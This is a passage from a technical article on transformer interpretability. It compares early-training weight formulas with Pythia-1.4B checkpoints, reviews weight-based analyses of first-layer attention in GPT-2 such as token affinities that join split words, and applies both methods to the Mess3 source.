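Removing the predicted part of the output table raised the network's loss above 8.006, the loss of a uniform guess. Removing the predicted part of the attention scores hardly changed the loss, so this network gained almost nothing from attending to some tokens more than others. Im and colleagues expected the attention scores to matter less because they grow last. The experiment confirms the direction of the attention weights at a stage when they barely affect predictions, whereas on Mess3 the attention pattern performed much of the computation.

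Im and colleagues ran a more realistic test on Pythia-1.4B, a language model with saved copies from throughout its training. It has MLPs, many heads and a learned embedding, so its weights have no direct counterparts in the formulas. They instead passed each token through the model separately and compared the resulting correlations between tokens with those from the formulas. Early in training, the correlations agreed strongly for the outputs of every layer, and for attention in every layer except the first. Later, the model matched the predicted correlations less closely, starting with the early layers, and heads in the middle of the network were the first to specialise.

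This comparison is weaker than the one on *TinyStories*. It compares covariance matrices, whose cosine similarity can never be negative and may be well above zero even for unrelated matrices. Im and colleagues also rescaled every row of the predicted matrices to the same length, which removes the predicted effect of token frequency. The one layer whose attention did not fit is also the only one that reads token embeddings directly, as a single-layer model does.

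### Position and token in the first layer of GPT-2

Researchers have studied that kind of layer in detail in GPT-2, an older language model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer in its smallest version. In Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, the analysis starts from the weights alone, with no text passed through the model. The token and place vectors in each embedding, together with a constant part in each query, split the attention score into six terms:

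| Destination contributes | Source contributes its token | Source contributes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Its token | Affinity between two tokens | Mixed term |
| Its place | Mixed term | Comparison of two places |
| Nothing (constant part of the query) | General pull of a token | General pull of a place |

Kamoda and colleagues removed each term in turn and measured how much the attention pattern changed. Removing the two mixed terms changed it least. The score is therefore approximately the sum of a part that depends on tokens and a part that depends on positions. The softmax turns that sum into a product, so a head's weight on a source is roughly a content factor times a position factor.

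A position's general contribution to the attention score rises almost linearly along the sequence. In the worked solution for Mess3, the same kind of steady rise made attention fade exponentially with distance. Comparing two positions adds a wave to the scores, but it almost vanishes after the softmax, and most of the weight falls on nearby tokens. GPT-2 thus learned from text a method that would also suit Mess3. This does not show that the heads update beliefs, since many patterns in text depend on nearby tokens.

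The first position is also unusual in both cases. In GPT-2, the entries of its place vector vary far more than those of the other place vectors. A vector like this would let layer normalisation shorten the first OV vectors on Mess3. Kamoda and colleagues explain it differently for GPT-2, as a way of making the first token a default target for attention that a head does not need elsewhere. The GPT-2 result shows that training can produce such a vector, but not that the networks trained on Mess3 have one.

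Unlike those networks, GPT-2 also relies heavily on which tokens are present. In some heads, the affinity term joins the pieces of a split word. When the current token is "iens", head 7 gives its two highest affinity scores, out of 50,257 tokens, to " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's affinities identify token pairs that are common in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, and the lowest head scored 0.29. Head 1, which scored 0.40, mostly matches a token with copies of itself. Rarer tokens tend to have a stronger general pull, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between pull and frequency in head 7.

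On real text, the average weights in head 7 followed the curve predicted from the place terms. Those in head 1 did not, which Kamoda and colleagues attribute to that head's very strong token affinities.

Linking "iens" back to "sap" helps later layers work with whole words, but it may not be the best use of attention for predicting the next token directly. The formulas of Im and colleagues count only a source's direct effect on the next token at the start of training. This could be why they did not fit the first layer of Pythia, although nobody has tested this explanation.

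Skip-trigram tables also have a counterpart in GPT-2. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looks for short lists of token patterns that account for a feature, meaning a direction in a head's output that responds to something recognisable in the text. One first-layer feature, for example, responds to "If … then". Choosing the patterns with gradients, which depend on actual inputs, covered more of a feature's occurrences with fewer patterns than choosing them from the weights alone. Summarising the enormous skip-trigram tables may therefore also require some knowledge of the text.

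### Two derivations applied to one source

| Method | Takes as known | Provides | Stops being valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal prediction | The probabilities of the source | Attention decay, and directions and relative lengths of vectors, after training | When the effect of a token depends strongly on other tokens |
| Tables from weights | The trained weights | The meaning of each weight, with no prediction of its value | When an MLP or an earlier layer mixes tokens first |
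| First steps of training | Token statistics, the architecture and the starting weights | All the weights, early in training | As the predictions move away from a uniform guess |

The formulas of Im and colleagues need only statistics, so one can also apply them to Mess3. The proof does not cover a vocabulary of three, but the leading terms still describe a sufficiently early stage of training from zero weights. In the running example, the vectors that the value matrix produces for the three tokens point 120° apart, as the derivation from beliefs requires. The probability that the current token matches the next one exceeds 1/3 by 0.059. The excess is 0.032 for the token one step back and 0.018 for the token two steps back, so the usefulness of a source falls by a factor of 0.55 per step, which is the decay eigenvalue.

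But this decay is in the training signal for the scores, and attention starts out uniform. For the weights to shrink by a factor of 0.55 per step, the scores must fall by the same amount at each step, and the first gradients do not produce equal drops. They also increase each token's attention to earlier copies of itself, because the current token is usually the most likely next token. In the networks that Piotrowski and colleagues trained, however, attention depends on distance and hardly at all on the tokens.

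If those networks began in the same way, later training must have removed the preference for copies and straightened the scores. Saving the weights of a Mess3 network every few steps would show whether this happens and how long the early formulas remain useful on a source whose final pattern is also known.
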